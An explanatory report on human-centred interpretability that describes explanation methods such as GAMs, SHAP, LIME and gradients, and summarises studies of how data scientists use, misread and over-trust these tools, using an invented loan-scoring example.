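# Human-centred interpretability: what explanation tools show and what developers need to understand a model

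## Explanation methods and the people who use them

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Interpretability tools, or explanation methods, are techniques and programs that produce an account of how a model behaves or why it gave a particular output. Doctors, judges and loan officers may see the results, but the people who run the tools are usually practitioners, meaning the data scientists, engineers and researchers who build, test or deploy models ("developers", for short). Human-centred interpretability looks at what these people need to know, how they read a tool's output and what they do next.

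Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, note that researchers have never agreed on how to distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability". Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, reserve "interpretable" for models whose logic people can read directly, and use "explainability" for techniques that explain other models from outside. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the two words as synonyms, as this report does.

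### Why a trained model is hard to read

Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its records of past loans. For each new application the network takes in a row of facts, such as income, the number of late payments and the share of the credit limit in use, and gives out an estimated chance that the applicant will repay. The bank lends when the figure is above 0.70. One applicant earns $40,000 a year, uses 80 percent of her credit limit and has paid late three times. Her score is 0.55 and the bank turns her down. (The bank and its figures are invented.)

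The network turns the row of facts into the 0.55 through many thousands of multiplications by numbers called weights. Engineers didn't choose these weights. Training adjusted them little by little until the network's outputs fitted the old loan records, and in general no single weight stands for anything a loan officer would recognise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A developer could check every multiplication and still not know why this applicant fell short. Models built from decision trees have a similar problem, because anyone can follow one small tree, but a boosted model adds up hundreds of them.

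Measuring how often the bank's network is right can miss faults in how it reaches its decisions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94 percent right on data held back from training, but an explanation of one of its predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The bank's network might similarly rely on an application number that happens to track defaults because of how a branch once filed its paperwork. An explanation that listed the application number among the causes of a refusal would show the developer the fault.

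People use explanation methods to find faults in models and to explain individual decisions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a bank must give reasons when it declines someone because of a credit score. Those reasons have to connect the score to identifiable features of the applicant's record.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

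Developers can avoid the unreadable network altogether by using an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough in form that people can read its workings directly. The most important example here is the generalized additive model, or GAM, which learns one curve for each feature and adds up the results. To score the applicant, the program looks up three late payments on the late-payment curve, 80 percent on the credit-use curve and $40,000 on the income curve, sums the values and converts the total into a probability. The developer can plot every curve and could see, for example, an unexplained dip in the income curve at one salary, which would affect every applicant with that salary.

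The evidence suggests that such a model need not be much less accurate than a black-box model on tables of data like the bank's. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced a GAM called the Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns its curves one feature at a time and can add terms for pairs of features. On a dataset of 32,561 people, it predicted income as well as LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program. Both scored 0.928 on a measure of how well a model ranks cases (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Both ran with default settings, so the comparison is rough, but later work points the same way. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) systematically reviewed published comparisons and found GAMs competitive, particularly on smaller datasets. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025)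 cites tests in which the Explainable Boosting Machine performed about as well as black-box boosting.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for decisions that matter instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. For the bank, this is hard to dispute, as long as the readable model really is readable. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that nobody can take in even a simple weighted sum if hundreds of features contribute to it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds a similar problem in GAMs that include pairs of features. The contour plots for these pairs can be too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's remedy is to force each pair into a simple shape, which gave about the same accuracy as an ordinary GAM on six benchmarks. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently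 interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other.

Rudin's advice also can't always be followed. Nobody knows how to build a large language model in a form that people can read, as Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, concede. In other cases the network already exists and somebody is responsible for what it does. The remaining option is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program computes after training. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one has to be explained with a simpler approximation. Every post-hoc method therefore leaves something out, and methods that leave out different things can disagree about the same applicant.

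### What each method takes in and gives out

Most post-hoc methods for tables of data are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its part in one prediction.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only the applicant's record and the ability to run the network. It makes many altered copies of the record, runs them through the network, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. This produces a short list of weighted features, such as late payments against her and income in her favour. The list holds only for applicants much like her.

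SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses the record, the network and a set of other applicants whose average score is, say, 0.75. It adds the applicant's facts one at a time, records how the score changes, and averages those changes over the different orders in which the facts could be added. Each feature gets one number, and the numbers add up to the whole drop from 0.75 to 0.55. They might be −0.12 for late payments, −0.10 for credit use, +0.02 for income and zero for the rest.

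A gradient measures how fast the network's score for a record would change if one feature rose very slightly and the others stayed the same. The method calculates a gradient for each feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients on image classifiers to map which parts of a picture mattered for a given label.

Gradient times input uses the same information but multiplies each slope by the feature's actual value. Suppose each late payment lowers the applicant's score by 0.05 and each extra $1,000 of income raises it by 0.005. The slope for late payments is ten times steeper, but three late payments contribute 0.15 in size and $40,000 of income contributes 0.20, so income ranks first. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows the same reversal with two investments and explains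 that the slope is useful for deciding what to change next, while the product shows what made up the present total.

Integrated gradients takes the applicant's record, the network and a reference input to compare the applicant with, such as an average customer or a row of zeros. It moves from the reference to the applicant in small steps and adds up the slopes (gradients) along the way. It gives each feature a score, and the scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the applicant and the reference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because a plain gradient can miss a feature completely. If the bank's network stops lowering its output once credit use passes 60 percent, the slope at 80 percent is zero, so a plain gradient gives credit use no weight even though it may have led the bank to refuse the loan.

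A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity, the numbers that pass between layers while the network processes a record, into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features have no names, so a person or a language model has to look at the records that activate each one and write a label, such as "short credit history, high balance". Most of this work concerns language models, but *XNNTab* (2025) applies the technique to networks trained on tables. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may play no causal part in the output.

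The newest tools skip the labelling and describe internal activity in ordinary sentences. They work on language models, so suppose the bank also uses one to read the applicant's covering letter. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to turn the activity at a single point in the text into a written description, and another to rebuild the activity from that description alone. The developer gets a few short paragraphs, which might mention that the applicant seems to have lost a job. These are easy to read, but the paper reports that while the theme was usually right, the details were often wrong. For example, a description produced from a text about a historical dynasty might name a king who never appears in the text.

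### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects what the model does, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many authors blurred this old distinction, and the loan example shows why blurring it is dangerous.

If a version of the bank's network responds to the application number, a tool that lists "application number" as the main cause of the refusal is faithful, but any loan officer who saw it would assume that the tool was broken. Another version might ignore late payments and respond to the applicant's postcode. A tool that lists "three late payments" for this version would satisfy everybody, including the applicant, even though setting her late payments to zero would leave her score at 0.55 and changing her postcode would raise it. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful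 explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a reoffending prediction and believes that it shows the model's reasoning.

Neither faithfulness nor persuasiveness has much to do with whether the prediction is correct. An explanation can faithfully show how a model reached a wrong answer, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes about language models that explain themselves, and a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer look right. Asking people whether an explanation seems accurate cannot establish that it is faithful, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works.

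Faithfulness is harder to assess than its definition suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any simplification loses information, and that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. A list of scores also comes without a statement of what the scores mean. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that competing tests all require an explanation's claim about the model to be correct but differ over what that claim is, which depends on the explanation's purpose. In the study of adverse credit decisions mentioned earlier, revolving credit became the largest contribution to a declined applicant's poor score when the applicant was compared with a different group of successful applicants, whose payment histories were closer to the applicant's own. The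 applicant's record and the model had not changed, and both rankings can be faithful because each describes a different comparison.

### From a question to an action

A good explanation is still only one step between a developer's question and her decision. The developer at the bank wants to know whether the network refused this applicant for a sound reason. She runs SHAP, gets a list of scores, and takes it to mean that late payments lowered the applicant's score more than anything else did. She then comes to believe that the network treats late payments sensibly, and may approve it for use.

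Each link can fail. The developer may ask a question the method cannot answer, for instance by studying a single refusal to learn whether the network is fair to young applicants. The output may be unfaithful to the network. The developer may misread a faithful output, for instance by taking −0.12 as what the applicant would gain from a clean payment record, when it measures her against the average applicant. The developer may also read the output correctly but conclude too much from it, because people over-trust explanations. Finally, the developer may take the wrong action or none at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 38.2 percent reported trouble fitting explanations into their workflow.

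Most research tests only the second link. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 56 percent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 percent included a study with users. (The language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 percent of a small sample, so the figures are approximate.)

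Human-centred evaluation judges a tool by what its users can understand and do with it. For example, it might test whether the developer can correctly state what the scores mean, or whether she finds the stray application number sooner with the scores than without them. Asking whether she liked the explanation only measures its plausibility.

Better performance also does not show that a tool is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random but meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. At the bank, such a tool would list plausible features beside good predictions and meaningless ones beside bad predictions. Loan officers would soon learn to overrule the network when it was wrong, although none of the lists reflected how it produced its scores. The lists might be good enough for the loan officers, but a developer could not use them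 to work out what to repair in the network.

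## What developers want to know about a model

People in the same company want different things from an explanation. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in banking, healthcare, transport and several other industries, about who asks for explanations and why. Most of the interviewees were data scientists, so the study describes other jobs mainly from data scientists' point of view.

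### Who asks, and when

Hong and colleagues sort people into three roles. Model builders are the data scientists and engineers who train a model and connect it to the company's data. Model breakers know the subject, the product or the law well enough to spot when the model is wrong, though they may know little about machine learning. At a bank they might be credit analysts, product managers or auditors. Model consumers use the predictions, such as a bank representative who has to tell a client why she can't have a loan. One person can fill more than one role.

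Developers' questions change as the work goes on. Before a model exists, builders ask breakers which facts about a customer should matter. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a paper together that explains each feature and why using it should not break the law.

While building a model, developers collect cases where they know what it should do and look for unusual ones that it might get wrong. They rank the features and check that the order makes sense. One interviewee found that the top features were usually banal and that anything new tended to appear around the fifth or sixth. Developers also compare models, such as last year's version with this year's. Many interviewees called this essential, but Hong and colleagues found no established method or common set of tools for it.

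After launch, developers usually want to know why something has gone wrong, and the model may not be the cause. One interviewee said the "grueling part" was working out whether the problem was in the model or in the software around it, and then finding the right person to fix it.

Much of this work happens between colleagues. Hong et al. describe it as comparing mental models, or different people's ideas of how a model behaves and how it should. One team's users expected that better grades or better law-school admission test results would never count against an applicant. The team built that rule into the model and could then guarantee it to the users, which a list of scores for individual applicants could not have done. When people and a model disagree, though, the people are sometimes wrong. A consultant in the study spoke of his clients' "superstitions", firm beliefs about their own data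 that turned out to be false.

Explanations also help developers win their colleagues' trust. One data scientist in finance gave plots and other material to his company's audit and legal teams so that they could defend his work to their superiors. Once the teams trusted him, he had more freedom in the kinds of model he could use. This practice is sensible, but it rewards developers for explanations that persuade auditors, whether or not those explanations are faithful to the model.

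*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with roughly 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether changes in the incoming data would affect the results. They also had to justify decisions to customers and get models through internal audits.

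The other 30 or so people described how their organisations used explanations in practice. The most common users were machine-learning engineers checking models before release, and people affected by the models rarely saw an explanation. Feature attribution was the most popular technique, usually in the form of Shapley values, the averaging method behind SHAP. Nobody reported deploying a technique that explains a model as a whole.

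The data scientists wanted to know where a model fails across many cases, but the tools in use explained one case at a time. Engineers at a company that reads drivers' facial expressions from video had this problem. They used heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, and found that a detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. They could check one video this way, but they had no useful way to combine the heatmaps from 100 million frames.

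Both studies predate the wide use of large language models, and some habits have changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, reports that more of them have started using explanation toolkits since 2023 and that they increasingly tailor the output of SHAP and LIME to its readers.

### A catalogue of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that people ask about AI systems. They started with existing explanation methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and discussed the result with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. The bank has nine categories. Three cover facts about the training data, the output and the model's performance, and a fourth covers how the model works overall.

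The other five concern particular predictions, and the applicant whom the bank refused with a score of 0.55 can illustrate them:

- **Why?** Which facts in her record led to 0.55?
- **Why not?** Why didn't she get the 0.70 that she needed?
- **What if?** What would she score with one late payment instead of three?
- **How to be that?** What is the smallest change that would get her the loan?
- **How to still be this?** How much could her record change with the bank still refusing her?

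The interviewees recalled 170 questions from users, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Some of the rest were about how the system would change over time, or what a term meant. "Why" questions ranked near the top, and people mostly asked them when a result surprised them. They had expected another outcome, so they often wanted to know "why not", which feature attributions don't answer well. One interviewee, who worked on a tool for managing stock, complained that LIME might attribute a poor sales forecast to a boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better.

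Only three of the questions were of the "what if" or "how to" kind, although interviewees recognised that data scientists already use such questions to debug models. The count may be low because Liao and colleagues learned about users through designers, all at one company. They point out this limitation and suggest studying data scientists too.

People who build software with language models often change the model's instructions but not its training, so they need their own catalogue of questions. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes interviews with 16 such developers. The researchers identified 141 statements about questions that came up when developers changed a prompt, and reduced them to 41 separate needs.

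### What happens when developers use the tools

*Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) reports three online surveys. In the first, with 212 people, respondents with a computer-science background wanted fewer explanations of ordinary software than other respondents did, but about as many explanations of AI systems. In the second, 17 computer-science students and professionals tried LIME and SHAP, and two-thirds did not find them useful for judging how far to trust a system.

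The third survey tested whether the tools helped people find faults. Weber introduced two faults into a well-known dataset of Californian house prices. He altered the income figures in a quarter of the records with house values above $200,000 and swapped the labels on longitude and the number of households. The explanations then showed latitude as very important and longitude as hardly important, which makes little sense for a house's location. Of 21 participants, two found one of the faults with SHAP and one found a fault with LIME. The participants as a group still rated their understanding of the model and their confidence in it highly.

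Fourteen of the 21 participants were students, and neither tool was designed for debugging, so the result is weak evidence about how often professionals would miss such faults. Weber suspects that experienced developers use these tools mainly to confirm what they already think. That would fit the interviews by Hong and colleagues, in which developers checked explanations against what they or their colleagues expected. People with no expectation about longitude have no reason to question its low score.

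For the TU Delft master's thesis *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) observed eight practitioners examining a small language model that summarised or simplified scientific papers. Each had about half an hour with a toolkit Beekman had built, which offered quality scores, attribution methods and a way to compare runs.

Seven of the eight developers began with a baseline run to see how the model behaved. Five described starting with a few examples and moving on to the full dataset if the results looked reasonable. All eight combined several kinds of evidence before reaching a conclusion. They read the model's outputs, checked whether the scores agreed with what they had read, and turned to methods such as SHAP if they were still unsure. Six compared runs, for example before and after changing the prompt.

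Every participant came across a method or score they didn't know, and six had to look it up, ask a question or consult a language model before they could continue. Learning the definition often wasn't enough, because they still didn't know what to do about the result. One participant said, "I wouldn't know how to spot good improvements." Beekman both designed the toolkit and analysed the sessions. He gave no training, so the study shows how people first respond to the tools, and people who had used them for a month might do better.

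Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language-processing models, and 73 percent were dissatisfied with current methods. Nelen (2024), in *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, built a tool around the needs of data scientists. The tool suited their way of working and helped them understand their models, but it didn't show them how to make the models more accurate.

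### Five questions and the evidence for each

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, matched each category in the question bank with techniques that could answer it. For questions about training data and performance, they recommended documentation and accuracy figures instead of explanation algorithms. Developers' questions also need several kinds of evidence.

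| Developer's question | Output that bears on it | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Is the data wrong? | Feature scores that clash with what experts expect; a plot of the model's output against one feature; records of where the data came from | Whether an odd pattern is a recording error or a fact about the customers |
| Will it fail on new cases? | Accuracy for separate groups of cases; hand-picked test cases; alerts when incoming data drifts; feature scores that expose a misleading clue | Failures that nobody thought to test for; how often a fault seen in one explanation recurs |
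| What would change this output? | What-if tools; counterfactuals, which give a small change to the input that alters the prediction | Whether the person could make that change, and whether it would alter the real outcome as well as the score |
| What should I fix? | Comparisons between versions of the model; influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction | Whether the fault is in the data, the model or the surrounding software; whether a repair will work |
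| Can I ship it? | Accuracy on data held back from training; comparison with the current model; explanations that auditors can check | How much error is acceptable, and who is responsible for it |

Some of these outputs are less useful in practice than they sound. An insurer in the study by Bhatt and colleagues tried using influence functions to show customers how it had priced similar drivers, but the method often picked out highly unusual drivers who strongly influenced everybody's prediction. A healthcare organisation found that counterfactuals could propose changes impossible in real life, so it let experts set limits on them.

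Developers can't answer every question about features from feature scores either. One data scientist wondered whether 5 of his 60 features might work just as well. The scores show how the 60-feature model uses its inputs, but he would have to train the 5-feature model to find out how accurate it is.

### A high score for age

Suppose the bank also has a boosted decision tree model for car loans. SHAP assigns −0.14 to one 38-year-old applicant's age, a far larger effect than it assigns to anything else in his record. This may be because people in their late thirties actually repay car loans less often, or because of a mistake in the data.

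Suppose the bank trained the model on 10,000 past loans. Customers took out 800 of these loans by phone, and the clerks left those customers' ages blank. A programmer later filled the blanks with 38, the average age of the other customers. Thirty percent of the phone customers defaulted, compared with 10 percent of the others. Only 200 of the other customers were 38.

The training data therefore contains 1,000 people recorded as 38, of whom 260 defaulted (240 phone customers and 20 others). The model learns that a 38-year-old has a 0.74 chance of repaying, while the average across all loans is 0.88. If nothing else in the applicant's record affects his score, SHAP attributes the whole difference of −0.14 to his age.

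The −0.14 would be faithful whether or not the pattern was real, because the model did lower its estimate in response to the number 38 and had no information about where that number came from. Even a perfect attribution method would produce the same value.

The developer would learn more by plotting the model's output against age. The line would drop at 38 and recover at 39. Real borrowers are unlikely to change so much for a single year. She could then count the customers of each age and find about five times as many 38-year-olds as 37-year-olds. To confirm the cause, she would need the original records or a colleague who remembered how the programmer had filled the blanks. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that her team sometimes discovered badly coded features by talking to people in other roles.

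The developer could then mark the missing ages as missing and retrain the model. The applicant's score would rise to about 0.90, but the model would now give lower scores to anyone whose age was blank, because those customers defaulted more often. The developer would have to ask the bank's managers and auditors whether the model should refuse people loans because a clerk didn't enter their age.

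## How data scientists misread and over-trust explanations

The developer in the car-loan example found the badly filled ages because the sudden drop at 38 made her suspicious. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues hid a very similar fault in a dataset and gave the dataset and an interpretability tool to 11 working data scientists, four of whom noticed something wrong.

### Six problems and eleven data scientists

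The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, to find out what usually goes wrong when people build and check models. Five of the six problems they identified were in the data: badly filled missing values, changes over time, duplicate categories, redundant features and arbitrary groupings of numbers. The sixth was that it is hard to work out how to improve a model from a handful of its mistakes.

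Kaur and colleagues then built all six problems into one exercise. They used a public dataset from the 1994 US census to train a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one in ten of the high earners, they replaced the real age with 38, the average age in the data. As a result, the model's predicted chance of high earnings spikes at age 38.

The 11 participants came from a large technology company. Each received a printed tutorial and a notebook (a document in which people can run code) containing the data, a trained model and one tool. Six had a GAM from InterpretML, which plots its own curves. Five had the SHAP software, which explained a boosted-tree model about as accurate as the GAM. After exploring the notebook, they answered ten questions, six of which concerned the problems below.

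| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Set age to 38 for 10 percent of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Labelled the same employer "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a name and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary groupings | Cut weekly working hours into four uneven bands | 3 |
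| Data that change | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases to debug from | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

On average, each participant noticed about two and a half of the six problems. The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more tests, counted as noticing. The average also overstates how much the tools helped, because people can doubt a model trained on data from 1994 without seeing a chart. The 11 participants could have noticed the four problems in the data itself a total of 44 times, but did so 11 times.

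The participants didn't realize how much they were missing. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Weber's much smaller test with house prices, described earlier, had a similar result.

### Reading the charts

To see whether this held more widely, Kaur and colleagues surveyed data scientists inside the company and on social media. They kept 197 of the 253 responses, discarding the rest mostly for gibberish or copied answers. Respondents saw the same dataset and models as the 11 participants, but as ready-made charts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the GAM or to SHAP, and to normal or scrambled charts. For the scrambled charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the features that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most.

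The survey asked people to describe what the axes of each chart represented. One axis always showed a score, and its title was simply "Score" or "Shap value". The researchers sorted the descriptions of that axis into four grades (figures are percentages of participants):

| Type of chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6 | 16.4 | 23.4 | 54.6 |
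| One feature across its values | 1.9 | 7.5 | 43.0 | 47.6 |
| Whole model | 1.9 | 1.9 | 48.2 | 48.0 |

People who got it wrong often thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data. A SHAP score measures a shift from a starting point that depends on the reference input. These shifts were in log-odds, unlike the probabilities in the loan example. The odds of a high income are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one, and log-odds are the logarithm of that figure. A score of 0.6 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 25 percent chance to about 38 percent, or a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. It does not mean that a high income is 60 percent likely.

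People can rank features correctly without being able to define the units, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to distinguish a general understanding of the charts from a deeper one. Some respondents may also have answered hastily. The units matter when a developer wants to know how much a feature contributed, or compares two charts. One of the 11 participants in the sessions complained that the charts' axes had different ranges. Many others didn't notice and misjudged the size of the contributions.

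People who had the GAM charts answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (for example, which feature ranked third) than people who had SHAP. They also felt more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort.

People who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users became more sceptical than SHAP users. But few people in any group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Scrambling made no detectable difference to how ready people thought the model was for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated it as ready, 14.2 percent were neutral and 18.3 percent gave it a low rating.

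Respondents had some basis for a high rating, because both models scored about 90 percent on test data, and some respondents cited those figures. But the test data came from the same altered dataset and would have contained the same false ages, so the scores could not have exposed the mistake. The rating was also hypothetical, and people might be more careful with a model their own employer was about to release.

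### Misuse, disuse and mental models

Kaur and colleagues borrow two terms from research on automation. Misuse means relying on a tool too much, and disuse means neglecting a tool that could help. Most of the 11 participants misused the tools, and their comments suggest several reasons.

Some data scientists took the charts at face value. A GAM user saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user checked the age result with a statistical test on the dataset and, when the test agreed with SHAP, gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the dataset contained the false ages, so the agreement confirmed only that the model had learned what was in the records.

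Some participants also trusted the tools because other people used them. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values, but reasoned that the tool was popular and that its makers must have had a reason for showing them. The SHAP user who ran the statistical test guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

People also readily invented reasons for what they saw. One survey respondent approved of a model that gave widowed people a higher chance of a large income, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit. Another, looking at a chart whose ranking the researchers had reversed, said that education, full-time work, marriage and race made the prediction sensible.

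The remark about widowed people also treats a fact about the model as a fact about the world. If the bank's network gives higher scores to people with higher incomes, SHAP will show that income raised the score. But the network may be wrong, so people with higher incomes don't necessarily repay more often. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research for this mistake, starting from a search that returned more than a thousand papers. It counts a paper as misusing SHAP or LIME if the paper presents their scores as evidence about real outcomes, even if the paper claims only an association. Researchers with time to revise their work can evidently make the same mistake as a data scientist answering a survey.

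Kaur and colleagues trace much of this to a mismatch between the conceptual model, which is what the designer intended the tool to do, and the mental model, which is what the user thinks it does. SHAP's designers meant it to divide the credit for a prediction. A user who thinks it uncovers the causes of high incomes will treat the spike at 38 as a discovery about 38-year-olds. Some respondents expected to use the charts for jobs that no such tool could do, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias.

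Two of the 11 participants had the opposite problem, disuse. One complained that the GAM software drew charts but didn't interpret them. The other, who had spotted the mismatched axes, couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to go back and check every answer, and finally asked whether SHAP counted as an interpretability tool. Careful reading had led this participant to give up on SHAP, while others who understood less kept using it.

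The study's sessions involved only one company, and both the sessions and the survey used a single table of data. Each lasted an hour or two at most, so people who had worked with the tools for months might have done better. The GAM and SHAP groups saw explanations of different models, because calculating SHAP scores for the GAM would have taken too long. The models were similarly accurate, but part of the advantage of GAM charts may come from the model and not the way the software presents it. No group worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding faults.

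### A comparison with no tool

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a control group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They recruited 119 practitioners and reused the census data with two of the earlier problems, the false ages and the duplicated education feature. Some participants got static charts from a GAM or SHAP. Others got an interactive program, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool, which let them filter the data and change a person's details to see the effect. The control group got a model and some basic code, but had to produce any further explanations themselves.

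Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The control group got 59 percent right, while the four groups with tools got between 41 and 44 percent. The control group also spent about 20 minutes on the questions on average, compared with three to five minutes for the others.

Each question had five options and two counted as correct, so blind guessing would score 40 percent. The groups with tools scored barely above that. But they weren't guessing, because many of their wrong answers looked right on the chart. For example, one question showed the bars that made up a prediction and asked what the model had predicted. A tempting wrong answer was based on the large negative bar for the intercept, which is the model's starting value before any features are added. To answer correctly, participants had to see that the positive bars added up to more than the negative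 ones.

The researchers explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for an answer that seems good enough because their time and attention are limited. People can get such an answer quickly from a clear chart. The control group had to read documentation and write code, which kept them looking at the data for longer. Interactive features didn't help, and participants found the interactive tools about as tiring as having no tool.

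The difference in scores may have more to do with effort than with the explanations themselves, so it doesn't show that explanations make people worse at understanding models. The control group could open a hint for each question, and one of the hints contained the same kind of chart that other groups saw from the start. Control participants opened about three of the five hints, while people with static charts opened one or two. So the control group saw some explanations, but only after deciding that they needed them.

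Participants received a $25 gift card regardless of their score, so they had little reason to work harder. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that a different task or payment might change the result. They cite a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who varied the difficulty of the explanations, tied pay to performance and found less over-reliance.

### When people can see how a model works

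If post-hoc charts invite misreading, showing people the model itself might be safer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Two of its authors had also worked on the 2020 study of data scientists.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some people saw this formula and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the formula used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but they set up the formulas so that both versions gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

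People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately, with an average error of $132,000 compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. They did not follow the model's advice on ordinary apartments more closely than the other groups did, although anyone who copied the model would have been more accurate.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price that was much too high. People who were shown the formula could see why it was wrong, but they corrected the mistake less than people who weren't. Their average estimates were $1.48 million when the formula used two features and $1.38 million when it used eight, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million for people who weren't shown it. The pattern held when the researchers repeated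 the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The effect disappeared when participants had to price all the apartments themselves before seeing the model. In the last experiment, the researchers warned some participants that the apartment might be an outlier. Without the warning, participants estimated $1.43 million if they saw the formula and $1.32 million if they didn't. With the warning, both groups estimated $1.27 million.

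Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they paid less attention to the strange apartment. People who had just worked out the model's price may also have stuck too close to it. The experiments didn't record what participants were thinking, so this is a conjecture, but the effect of the warning fits it. The findings may not carry over to data scientists, who have more practice with formulas. Still, a developer reviewing many cases with every coefficient on the screen could overlook an odd case for the same reason.

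Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether explanations helped 796 members of the public choose the better of two models. Both models predicted Airbnb prices in New York, but one had been trained on Los Angeles listings and was less accurate. Participants saw a bar chart of important features for each model and said which model would be more accurate. One group saw bars of random lengths as a placebo.

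People with SHAP charts chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time, against 54.8 percent for people with random bars. People who saw the weights of two simple linear models did no better than those with random bars, at 50.9 and 54.2 percent. Most of SHAP's advantage came from a version of the data with extra features that were often empty. Even there, people with random bars were right 60.2 percent of the time, perhaps because they picked the model with the smaller error on the displayed example. The number of features in the chart made no detectable difference, so short formulas, which help people guess a model's output, may not help them judge whether the model is good.

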